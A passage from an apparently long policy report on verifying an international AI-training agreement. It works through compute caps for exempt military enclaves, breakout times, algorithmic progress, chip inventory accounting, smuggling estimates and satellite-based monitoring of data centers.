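training time = total FLOP ÷ (H100-equivalents × 989 trillion × utilization)

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers multiply the same quantities to calculate how much computation each customer has used. Outsiders would not see such records for an exempt enclave, so negotiators can only calculate how much computation its chips could perform if the state used all of them for training.

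The figures below assume 40% utilization, at which one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. At 50%, every run would take a fifth less time. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside declared sites, perform 5.5 × 10^20 operations a day and need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with three days for ten thousand H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
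|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 2,600 (as many as Venado) | 11 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 293 days |
| 44,000 (as many as El Capitan) | 16 hours | 67 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

These are the shortest plausible times. A state would also need chips for experiments and failed attempts, and might not want to pause its intelligence work during the run. But negotiators cannot count on these delays, because a state can copy a tested training method from one of its companies and may consider the model worth a few weeks without intelligence analysis.

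### Choosing a breakout time

Negotiators can turn the formula around. They decide how long a forbidden run should take at the least, and calculate how many chips would allow it:

capacity cap = training threshold ÷ (989 trillion × utilization × breakout time)

| Breakout time | Cap at 10^24 FLOP | Cap at 10^25 FLOP | Cap at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 975 | 9,750 | 97,500 |
| 90 days | 325 | 3,250 | 32,500 |
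| 1 year | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |

The breakout time has to cover both detection and response. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days and the other states need 60 days to agree on sanctions and cut off chip supplies. A state that starts its run the day after an inspection has 150 days, so a cap meant to keep the run below 10^24 FLOP would have to be about 195 chips. Nobody has estimated breakout times for real states in any detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how long a state would need to build a covert data center from various starting points.

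A fixed response time can also become too slow. In Gan's model, the trailing country at first needs 12 months to catch up in secret, but a year later it needs only 8.6. A rival that then took ten months to detect the cheating would meet the original one-year standard and still be too late. Gan assumes that both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause. A cap would stop this growth inside the enclaves, which is an advantage over an agreement that only forbids certain uses of chips.

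It is harder to limit how long a government is willing to train a model. Commercial developers rarely train one model for years, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, put the typical run at about 100 days and the practical maximum at about 18 months. An agreement that held back everyone else's models would weaken the reason for hurrying, and a government might accept a three-year run if its rivals were not advancing. A cap that slows a run therefore does not necessarily make it pointless, but it does give other states more time to notice.

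At a low threshold, the cap becomes too small for ordinary military work. A cap of 325 H100-equivalents would give a 90-day breakout time at 10^24 FLOP, but Venado holds about eight times that many and El Capitan about 135 times. If the parties set the cap high enough for such sites, they would have almost no time to respond to a violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that monitoring chips inside controlled sites has no obvious breaking point, because every chip is observed however little computation a violation needs. A cap on an unmonitored enclave does have one, because lowering the threshold shortens the breakout time proportionally. An agreement with a low threshold would therefore need to check how the enclave uses its chips as well as cap their number.

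### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, a cap limits training less, even if the number of chips never changes. Epoch AI examined 231 language models and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is close to the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use.

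A cap of 8,000 gives a breakout time of one year at 10^26 FLOP. After two years of threefold annual gains, an equally capable model would need only a ninth of the computation, and the enclave could train it in 41 days. The parties would have to lower the cap to about 890 to restore the full year. The new cap would be about 2,400 at the slow end of Epoch AI's interval and about 290 at the fast end.

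Other estimates of the yearly gain are similar. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, based on the falling price of running models after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both results alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one estimate concerns training and another concerns the price of running finished models.

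MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. It measures how quickly the least training computation used to reach each level of ability fell. The overall estimate, about 60-fold a year, depends partly on weights that the author chose by judgment. At that rate, a cap of 8,000 would have to fall to about 130 after one year and to about 2 after two. This kind of progress matters for displacement because a state may only want to match a model that its rivals or its own companies already have.

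All these rates come from a period when companies competed freely. They might be lower under an agreement that restricted research, as MIRI's draft would. A small enclave might also benefit less than a large company, since some improvements help mainly in large training runs. But even the threefold rate would require a ministry to give up two-thirds of its remaining chips every year, which no military is likely to accept for long. The parties could start with a generous cap and lower it in steps, but the breakout time would then be shortest in the first years, when inspectors had the least experience.

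### Lower precision and existing models

The caps above assume 16-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek trained much of its V3 model with 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. If the threshold counts every operation equally, an enclave that switches to 8-bit arithmetic would reach it in about half the time without adding chips. To keep the same breakout times, negotiators would have to halve the caps, from 325 to about 160, or from 8,000 to 4,000.

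A state can save far more by continuing to train an existing model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both models are freely available, and both were trained with more compute than their draft would allow. A cap of 325 chips gives 90 days' warning before a new model reaches 10^24 FLOP, but the same chips could use up the draft's allowance of 10^23 FLOP for further training in nine days. With 8,000 chips, using up that allowance would take nine hours.

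A state could also split one large run into several smaller ones that each stay below the threshold, with each run continuing to train the model from the last. Seferis and Fist think regulators could detect this in commercial clouds, where providers know their customers and can record each job's computation, memory and network traffic. Their method needs those records, so it would not work in an exempt enclave. A cap still helps there because it limits the total computation an enclave can perform in a year, however the state divides it into runs.

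### Several enclaves working together

If an agreement caps each site at 325 H100-equivalents, a state with ten sites has 3,250. Working together at full efficiency, the ten sites would reach 10^24 FLOP in nine days, while one site would take 90. Until recently, slow connections between distant sites made this impractical. Newer methods let each site train alone for longer before sending a compressed summary of its changes to the model.

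Seferis and Fist describe early experiments that trained models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight H100s each, using about 500 times less communication than standard training. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger run, in which participants who could join or leave at any time trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The model performed about as well as conventionally trained models of similar scale. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

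That is only about a thousandth of the largest known training run, so it does not prove that distributed training would work at the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research that does not settle this, but warns that advances in distributed training could make frontier runs hard to detect physically within a decade. Military enclaves also suit distributed training better than the open internet does, because one ministry controls all the sites, can install identical chips and may already have fast private cables between them.

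MIRI found a related gap in its draft, which counts separate chips as one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second or if they work on one task together. A state could hide thousands of chips in small groups, each below the limit for declared sites, and deny that the groups were connected. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates such networks by extrapolating from published experiments. It argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of locations and that one of the technicians who visited them would probably report it. A state that pools exempt enclaves avoids this problem because it needs only a few sites, which are already known to exist.

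Connection speed matters less with the newer methods. At one byte per parameter, an update to a 100-billion-parameter model is 100 gigabytes and takes 32 seconds to cross a 25-gigabit-per-second link. That delay would severely slow standard training, which exchanges updates at every step, but a method that exchanges them only every few minutes could tolerate it.

Much tighter limits could work. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link would carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the far larger updates that training requires. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables, but not to any code. If such limits slowed training tenfold, an enclave could hold 3,250 chips and still need 90 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Analysts could run models much as before, but even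 lawful fine-tuning would be very slow unless it fit within one group.

### Caps per site, per state or as a share

A cap on each site is the easiest to apply because inspectors can check one site without knowing about the others. But the state can open more sites, so the agreement would also have to limit their number or require slow connections between them.

A cap on the state's total removes the benefit of opening new sites. It also lets the military decide where to put its chips, such as most in one large center and a few at distant bases. But the total is only as reliable as the list of sites, and two allies could still halve their breakout time by pooling their enclaves. Equal caps for every state would suit two rivals that wanted parity, but would also allow a small country as much unmonitored computing as the United States. A treaty with many members would therefore probably need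 different limits for different states.

A third possibility is to exempt a fixed share of each state's computing. This adjusts to the size of the country, but even a small share gives a poor guarantee of breakout time. For a state with 5 million H100-equivalents, 1 percent is 50,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. If the state's computing doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the same 1 percent would be 800,000 after two years, and the run would take less than four days.

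Such a share is large partly because frontier developers use only some of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the computing in operation at the end of 2025, including the chips that served its customers. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A cap set as a percentage of all national computing would therefore count chips unrelated to frontier training, and the military's allowance would grow whenever more of those chips were added. A fixed total for each state, with a limit on the links between sites, would be much safer.

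### What to count

The simplest cap would limit the number of chips, but states replace old chips with faster ones. Based on figures for Nvidia's racks, a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. A ministry that replaced 325 H100s with 325 Blackwells would stay within the cap but cut its breakout time for a 10^24 FLOP training run from 90 days to 36.

Counting H100-equivalents solves this problem as long as the parties agree on how to convert each new chip. MIRI's draft also uses a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Sixteen H100s score 253,440 trillion bit-operations a second with either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, because 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast but uses half as many bits. Manufacturers therefore gain nothing under this measure by designing a chip that is slow at 16 bits and very fast at 8.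 But the measure does not by itself correct a breakout time that negotiators calculated from 16-bit speeds.

Memory is a useful second limit. After the simulations, MIRI changed its definition so that a cluster must also be declared if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Otherwise a cheater could choose slow chips with plenty of memory and fit more of them into each undeclared cluster. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run and requires five times as many locations. The disadvantage for an enclave is that lawful work also needs memory. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model alone take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each.

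A cap on electricity would be easier to enforce physically, because a site cannot use more than its supply can deliver. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, a cap of 8,000 H100-equivalents would correspond to about 8 megawatts, and a cap of 325 to about a third of a megawatt. But newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a fixed electricity cap would allow more training each time a site replaced its chips with newer ones. On a large base, a third of a megawatt would also be hard to distinguish from the power that barracks and workshops use. Electricity is therefore better as a cross-check on a cap in H100-equivalents than as the cap itself.

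### Frontier runs in 2026

Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest one it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth could be slower, because Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training times, which developers cannot extend indefinitely.

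A cap of 8,000 H100-equivalents would keep an enclave well behind such runs. The enclave would need five years to repeat Grok 4's training run and about 50 years for one ten times as large. It would need about 11 weeks to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By comparison, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs of that size in a month, and expected that number to more than double by the end of 2026.

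Without a cap, classified computing could come much closer to the frontier. The $9 billion request for US intelligence agencies would buy an estimated 140,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents. If the agencies could use them all for one run, they could match Grok 4's training computation in 9 to 15 weeks.

The threshold also determines how many developers an agreement affects, and so how many have staff and methods that a state might want to move. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4, and 10^24 is one five-hundredth. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A ban at 10^26 would at first stop only the largest companies, and a government would need a large enclave to continue their work in secret. A ban at 10^24 would also stop many smaller developers, whose training runs would fit easily into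 existing enclaves.

### Would a cap weaken defense?

Armed forces can object that a cap would limit their lawful work as much as forbidden training. El Capitan, a supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, has more than five times the 8,000 H100-equivalents that a cap based on a one-year breakout time would allow, even with the training threshold set at 10^26 FLOP. A cap set in peacetime could also leave an army short of computing power in a war, especially against an enemy that had not joined the agreement.

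A cap would restrict some uses of AI more than others. Running a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 200 billion operations per token. At 10% utilization, which allows for the inefficiency of serving many users, 325 H100s could process about 14 billion tokens a day. Shared among 100,000 analysts, that is roughly 100,000 words each per day, more than an analyst is likely to read. Even a strict cap would therefore leave enough capacity for translation and ordinary questions. It would restrict video analysis and AI agents that work around the clock much more, and the military's use of both is likely to grow.

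The best reply is that a cap need only apply to computing that is exempt from monitoring. The military could use any number of other chips if it accepted checks on them, perhaps the lighter ones that Scher and colleagues propose for sensitive sites. El Capitan could stay as it is if the United States let inspectors confirm that it was not training large models. Commercial data centers could provide extra computing in a war. Aarne and Petrie worry that states could use nominally civilian chips to get around limits on military AI, but a ministry with a small enclave could also use those chips for its less secret work.

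This reply will not satisfy an agency whose most secret work is also its largest. For example, an agency that processes intercepted calls on 50,000 chips cannot move 42,000 of them into monitored buildings without exposing some of what it does. The other parties would then have to either accept a higher cap, which would shorten the breakout time, or make the agreement without that state.

A treaty could allow a state at war to exceed its cap temporarily, but it would have to require notice before the new chips arrived. An enclave that grew from 8,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 29 days instead of a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

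## Declared chip inventories and the chips that escape them

A capacity cap works only if other states can find out how many chips an enclave holds. The state that runs the enclave would declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the declaration with deliveries, removals and what they find on site. These checks can make it hard to remove a listed chip unnoticed. They are much less effective against chips that were never listed, and estimates of the number a large state could hold range from 10,000 to more than a million H100-equivalents.

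### What a state would declare

An enclave's declaration would need more detail than the register that Scher and colleagues propose for ordinary data centers, because inspectors could not make up for gaps by watching how the chips are used. Each entry would also give something away:

| Entry | Use to inspectors | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of each type of chip | Comparing the enclave with its cap | How much data the agency can process |
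| Serial numbers | Recognizing a chip that belongs at another site | When and from whom the agency bought its chips |
| Power and cooling capacity | Limiting how many chips could run at once | Plans to expand |
| Deliveries | Comparison with manufacturers' sales records | When a new project started |
| Removals and failures | Tracing chips that left | How hard the agency works its equipment |

The declaration could leave out phones and office computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that a state would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. Gaming chips are harder to leave out. A MIRI researcher thinks a state could buy many of them and modify them for AI, though other states would probably notice. A treaty could require states to declare gaming chips at any site that holds more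 than a certain number.

An agency could use a sealed commitment to keep its chips' serial numbers secret until an inspector needs them, though it cannot hide the size of its enclave from the states that enforce the cap. For each chip, the agency joins the serial number to a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that produces a short code and is impractical to reverse. It hands over only the codes. Later an inspector picks some of them, and the agency reveals the serial and random numbers used to produce them. The inspector repeats the calculation and then looks for the chips. If the agency substituted a different serial number, the code would not match. Serial numbers follow patterns, so without the random number a foreign intelligence service could try every likely one until it found a match.

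Sealing can hide duplicate entries. If a state lists the same chip at two sites with different random numbers, the two codes look unrelated, and inspectors discover the duplicate only if they open both.

Inspectors would not have to open many codes to find a large discrepancy. If 5 percent of the listed chips had disappeared, a random check of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would also have to choose chips in the building and ask for their codes. If the state had added 1,000 undeclared chips to 20,000 declared ones, a similar number of checks would probably find one, but only if inspectors could choose from every room. The state can prove that it has the listed chips by showing them, but it cannot prove in the same way that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* includes this problem among the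 challenges of verifying AI agreements.

### The chip balance

Nuclear accountants keep track of uranium with a balance that can also be used for chips:

opening stock + deliveries − removals − failures = closing count

If inspectors count more or fewer chips than the balance predicts, some have arrived or left without a record. Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they come in whole units and an honest count should match exactly.

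Suppose an enclave starts the year with 20,000 H100s. The ministry writes off 5 percent of them as failed and receives 1,000 replacements:

20,000 + 1,000 − 0 − 1,000 = 20,000

Inspectors find 20,000 working chips, as the ministry declared, but the count does not show whether the 1,000 discarded chips had really failed. If the ministry kept 1,000 working chips each year and reported them as discarded, its inventory would still balance, and it would have 1,000 uncounted H100s after one year and 5,000 after five. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. With 5,000, the ministry could reach 10^24 FLOP in six days or 10^25 in two months.

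Inspectors could judge the ministry's claim if they knew how often AI chips fail, but MIRI's researchers know of no good estimate of how long the chips last. If 3 percent of chips failed each year, independently of one another, the enclave would lose about 600, give or take 50, and a claim of 1,000 would be implausible. But heat, workload and age could all affect the rate. If it might be anywhere from 2 to 6 percent, an honest ministry could lose between 400 and 1,200 chips, so inspectors could not tell whether a claim of 1,000 was false.

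A treaty could avoid the need to determine whether a chip had really failed by allowing a replacement only in exchange for the old chip. An inspector would check the serial number and watch someone destroy the chip. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the ministry was not destroying empty casings with copied serial numbers. An agency might refuse to let equipment that had handled secret data leave the building, but it could crush the chips on site. Without such an exchange, the cautious course would be to count every unreturned chip as working, which would use up the enclave's cap a little faster each year.

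Investigators found a much larger gap of this kind at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. Epoch AI assumes that most of the other 50,000 were newer Blackwell chips, which would make them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

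The gap does not prove that anyone smuggled the chips, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to another site. But the gap could be seen only because import records could be compared with an on-site count. If inspectors could not enter an enclave, they would have only the delivery records, from which they could learn what the ministry had bought but not what it still had.

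Accounting for chips is also much more precise than accounting for how companies use them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload, with its chip-hours, user, model and data, and publish totals for each kind of work. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. In an enclave of 20,000 H100s, 6 percent of a year's chip-hours equals 1,200 chips running all year, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A competent inventory should not miss 1,200 chips, although it cannot show what the chips compute.

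### Checks from the factory to the server room

#### Factory and sales records

The count would begin at the chip factories. A MIRI researcher suggests that inspectors install cameras there and make spot checks, counting components at different stages of production and confirming that workers dispose of defective ones. Rejects pose the same problem as failed chips in an enclave. A factory that makes a million chips a year could divert 10,000 working chips by overstating its reject rate by one percentage point, and its records would still balance.

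Factory records cover only new chips, and they become unreliable once a buyer passes the chips on. In November 2026 a rack of 72 Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, although American export rules restrict such sales to China. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How the rack reached China is unconfirmed. If Gigabyte's account is right, the sales record was out of date within about a year.

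Nvidia plans to check the location of chips at specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, estimates that the tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The tool might therefore detect that a rack had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not that it had moved from a company's data center to an army base ten miles away. It would be even less useful for chips in the enclave, since the most secure computers have no connection to outside networks.

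#### Tags and seals

Inspectors could attach a tag to each server to identify it and a seal that breaks if someone opens the server. On later visits they could check the seals instead of opening every server again. The host would want to make sure the seals contained no listening devices, and the inspectors would want to make sure nobody could copy the seals.

Seals work best on equipment that nobody needs to touch, such as spare servers in a warehouse. A working data center needs constant repairs. If 5 percent of chips fail each year and each server holds eight, technicians would have to open about a third of the servers annually just to replace chips. Inspectors would need to live nearby and reseal the servers after each repair, or leave many of them unsealed until the next visit. Someone could remove the chips from an unsealed server or replace them with faster, undeclared ones, so inspectors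 would still have to check a sample of serial numbers.

#### Counting at the gate

Inspectors who watch the exit of a factory can count what it produces without seeing how it is made. The United States and the Soviet Union used this method at missile plants under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The method suits objects that are large, few and hard to mistake for anything else.

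A person could carry several chips in a briefcase, but a bare chip is useless until technicians mount it in a server. To add 1,000 chips to an enclave, a state would have to truck in 125 eight-chip servers, along with network equipment and cooling. Gate monitoring could therefore catch an attempt to add thousands of chips even if it missed a few dozen.

Inspectors at a missile plant mainly needed to know what came out, but inspectors at an enclave would also have to watch what went in, because the greatest threat to a cap is chips from elsewhere. A checkpoint would be more practical at the entrance to the data hall than at the gate of a large base. Almost everything that passes through the hall entrance is computer equipment, while much of the traffic through the gate is unrelated and includes weapons and other secret cargo that the host would not let foreigners examine. The host would then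 have to close or seal the hall's other entrances, including the loading docks and emergency exits.

Counting chips at a facility's gate gives a correct total only if inspectors know how many chips were inside when the count began. If 5,000 undeclared chips were already there, the total would be 5,000 too low even if every later gate record were accurate.

#### Inspections with secrets covered

Inspectors therefore have to enter the building at least once. Before a visit, the host could log users out, switch off screens and cover labels that identify a project. Inspectors would count the servers, open a random sample and compare serial numbers with the sealed list. They would not need to see any code or data.

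The host could also cover equipment that is itself secret, but this creates places to hide chips. A covered cabinet the size of the Shanghai rack could hold about 180 H100-equivalents. Ten could hide 1,800, more than a fifth of a cap of 8,000. A treaty could limit the covered space, or require the host to prove that a covered cabinet draws too little power to contain many working chips.

Inspectors may also miss diverted chips if they only check whether the servers work. Epoch AI's list of diverted chips includes 2,400 from a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, but they were checking that the equipment was properly installed.

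With a few days' notice, a state could also move surplus chips to another enclave and return them after the inspectors left. Simultaneous visits to all of a state's enclaves would prevent this, as would a ban on moving equipment between the announcement and the end of the inspection. Neither would expose chips that the state kept at an undeclared site.

### How many chips could escape the count

Nobody knows how many chips a thorough search would miss. Three estimates give some idea of the scale, though they measure different things:

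| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A MIRI researcher's guess | 10,000–500,000 | Chips that monitors would miss under MIRI's draft agreement |
| AI Futures Project | 200,000–2.8 million | Chips China could divert before a deal in 2029 |
| Epoch AI | 290,000–1.6 million | Chips that smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025 |

The MIRI figure is explicitly a guess. It covers both chips that states hide before the agreement begins and other hardware, such as gaming chips, that they could pool for AI work.

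#### The estimate in Plan A

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The forecasters assume that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. According to Astral Codex Ten, American investigators would search the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find chips outside the large data centers.

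The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so even small percentages are large amounts of computing power. Two figures for the Chinese project have caused some confusion. The forecasters' median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75 percent of the total, before they allow for the chance that the United States detects the project. In the storyline where China cheats, the project has only about 500,000, or 0.25 percent. Both figures are within the estimated range. Detection might account for some of the difference, but the smaller figure is an assumption for one story, not a revised estimate. The 1.5 percent that Astral Codex Ten uses would be 3 million, slightly above the top of the range, so it is a cautious figure for planning.

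These estimates differ from MIRI's mainly because they are based on a different total for the world's computing. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The same 0.1 to 1.4 percent of that stock would be between 22,000 and about 310,000, well within the MIRI researcher's guess.

The Plan A estimate is weakest where it has to predict behavior. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and still describe the subject as very uncertain. The standard of "unambiguous evidence" is also demanding. A government might strongly suspect a much smaller diversion, but other states might not agree to act on its suspicions. If China expected a treaty several years in advance, it could start diverting chips much earlier than the forecasters assume.

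#### Evidence from smuggling

Smuggling provides evidence of what people have actually done, though most of it is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing. It reaches this figure in two ways:

- It adds up allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for error, and scales them up for cases that nobody discovered. The median is about 530,000.
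- It multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the chips each probably sold, then adds an allowance for buyers who did not use these sellers. The median is about 700,000.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer, so the two methods should give about the same answer. They do, but both have wide margins of error. The method based on allegations depends on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 10 percent instead of 80, the same cases would imply eight times as many chips.

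The allegations are uncertain too. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company. They explicitly allege that equipment worth $510 million reached China, but other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did.

Other estimates are broadly similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Online listings implied that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method for its estimate of sales,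 so an error in that method could affect all three estimates.

Researchers can individually document only a tiny fraction of the estimated number of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry, so smuggled chips have reached organizations close to those that would run an enclave.

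Chip smuggling is an imperfect guide to cheating on a treaty. The smugglers broke American export rules, but selling the chips inside China is legal, so buyers there had little reason to hide them from their own government. China could declare all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and put them in monitored data centers. It could also leave them out, and American sales records would not reveal the omission because they list the chips as sold to countries such as Malaysia. Before a treaty began, negotiators would therefore have to compare each country's declaration with its imports and look for chips that several countries had lost track of.

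#### Whether hidden chips wear out

Hidden chips would fail over time, but probably too slowly to solve the problem. At the 5 percent annual rate used above, a stock of 100,000 would still have about 60,000 working chips after ten years. If each year's improvements in algorithms tripled what a chip could achieve, even the shrinking stock could train increasingly capable models.

Hidden chips would matter less under Plan A because the monitored companies would keep adding chips and training better models. A secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with them, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. If an agreement instead stopped everyone else's progress, the same hidden chips could put a state further ahead each year.

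### Uncounted chips inside a known enclave

A state might hide chips in an enclave because an undeclared site would cost more and would incriminate the state if inspectors found it. If inspectors found extra chips in an enclave, the state could blame a clerical error.

The effect on a cap depends on how many chips the state adds in proportion to those it declared. The table uses two caps worked out earlier, 8,000 H100-equivalents for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and 325 for 10^24, at 40% utilization:

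| Uncounted H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP with 8,000 declared | Time to 10^24 FLOP with 325 declared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 325 days | 22 days |
| 10,000 | 163 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 27 days | 7 hours |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 1.4 hours |

If the number of uncounted chips equals the cap, the breakout time is halved. In the earlier example, the ministry could hide 1,000 chips by reporting false failures. Those chips would barely shorten the breakout time under the larger cap, but would cut it by three-quarters under the smaller one.

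Negotiators could lower the cap to allow for hidden chips, but this works only if there are few of them. If they wanted a one-year breakout time at 10^26 FLOP and expected a state to have 3,000 hidden H100-equivalents, they could set the cap at 5,000 instead of 8,000. However, the low end of the MIRI researcher's guess is 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents. A state with that many could reach 10^26 FLOP in 293 days even if its enclaves were allowed no chips. If it had hundreds of thousands, as the other estimates suggest, no cap on declared chips would provide a long warning.

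The enclave's electricity supply makes the largest additions less likely. Adding 100,000 H100-equivalents to a site with 8,000 would raise its demand from about 8 megawatts to 108. Adding 1,000 would be much easier, especially if the state had built spare capacity for future equipment. An enclave is therefore better suited to hiding a few thousand chips than the hundreds of thousands in the larger estimates, which would need big data centers of their own.

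A treaty would also have to specify what happens when a count is slightly wrong. Clerks make mistakes, and a single misplaced delivery should not end an agreement. In an enclave of 8,000 chips, a 1 percent error of 80 chips shortens a one-year breakout time by less than four days. The parties could accept a discrepancy of that size if the state explained it and corrected the list before the next inspection. If they accepted such discrepancies without a correction, a state could add 80 chips at every inspection and never break the rule.

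## Signs visible from outside an enclave

If inspectors cannot enter an enclave, other states have to judge from outside whether restricted training has moved there. They can study its buildings, heat output, power supply and purchases, and track the people who know how to train large models. Almost every sign has an innocent explanation, so the best evidence is a sudden change or a mismatch between two sources that should agree.

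### Why a known building is harder to judge

Unlike an undeclared site, an enclave is already known and has a lawful reason to grow, so its growth is hard to interpret from outside. The speculative article *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing could hide a data center for a secret AI program. It cites signs of underground construction and notes that the site's military purpose explains the security. An ordinary command center would also have guards and underground rooms, so these features are little evidence of an AI program.

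Observers of an enclave at least know its location, which makes satellite images more useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding data centers from scratch.

It also describes two cases where images of a data center did not match other information about it. In Memphis, xAI was eligible for permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. Also in April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data center in the United Arab Emirates were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Khazna was probably just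 exaggerating its progress, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

### Buildings and cooling equipment

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts use this equipment to estimate a data center's power:

1. They identify the type of cooling in a satellite image, count the units and measure features such as the fans.
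2. They calculate the capacity of each unit with a formula derived from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves can use.
4. To estimate the site's total demand, they usually multiply the IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others.

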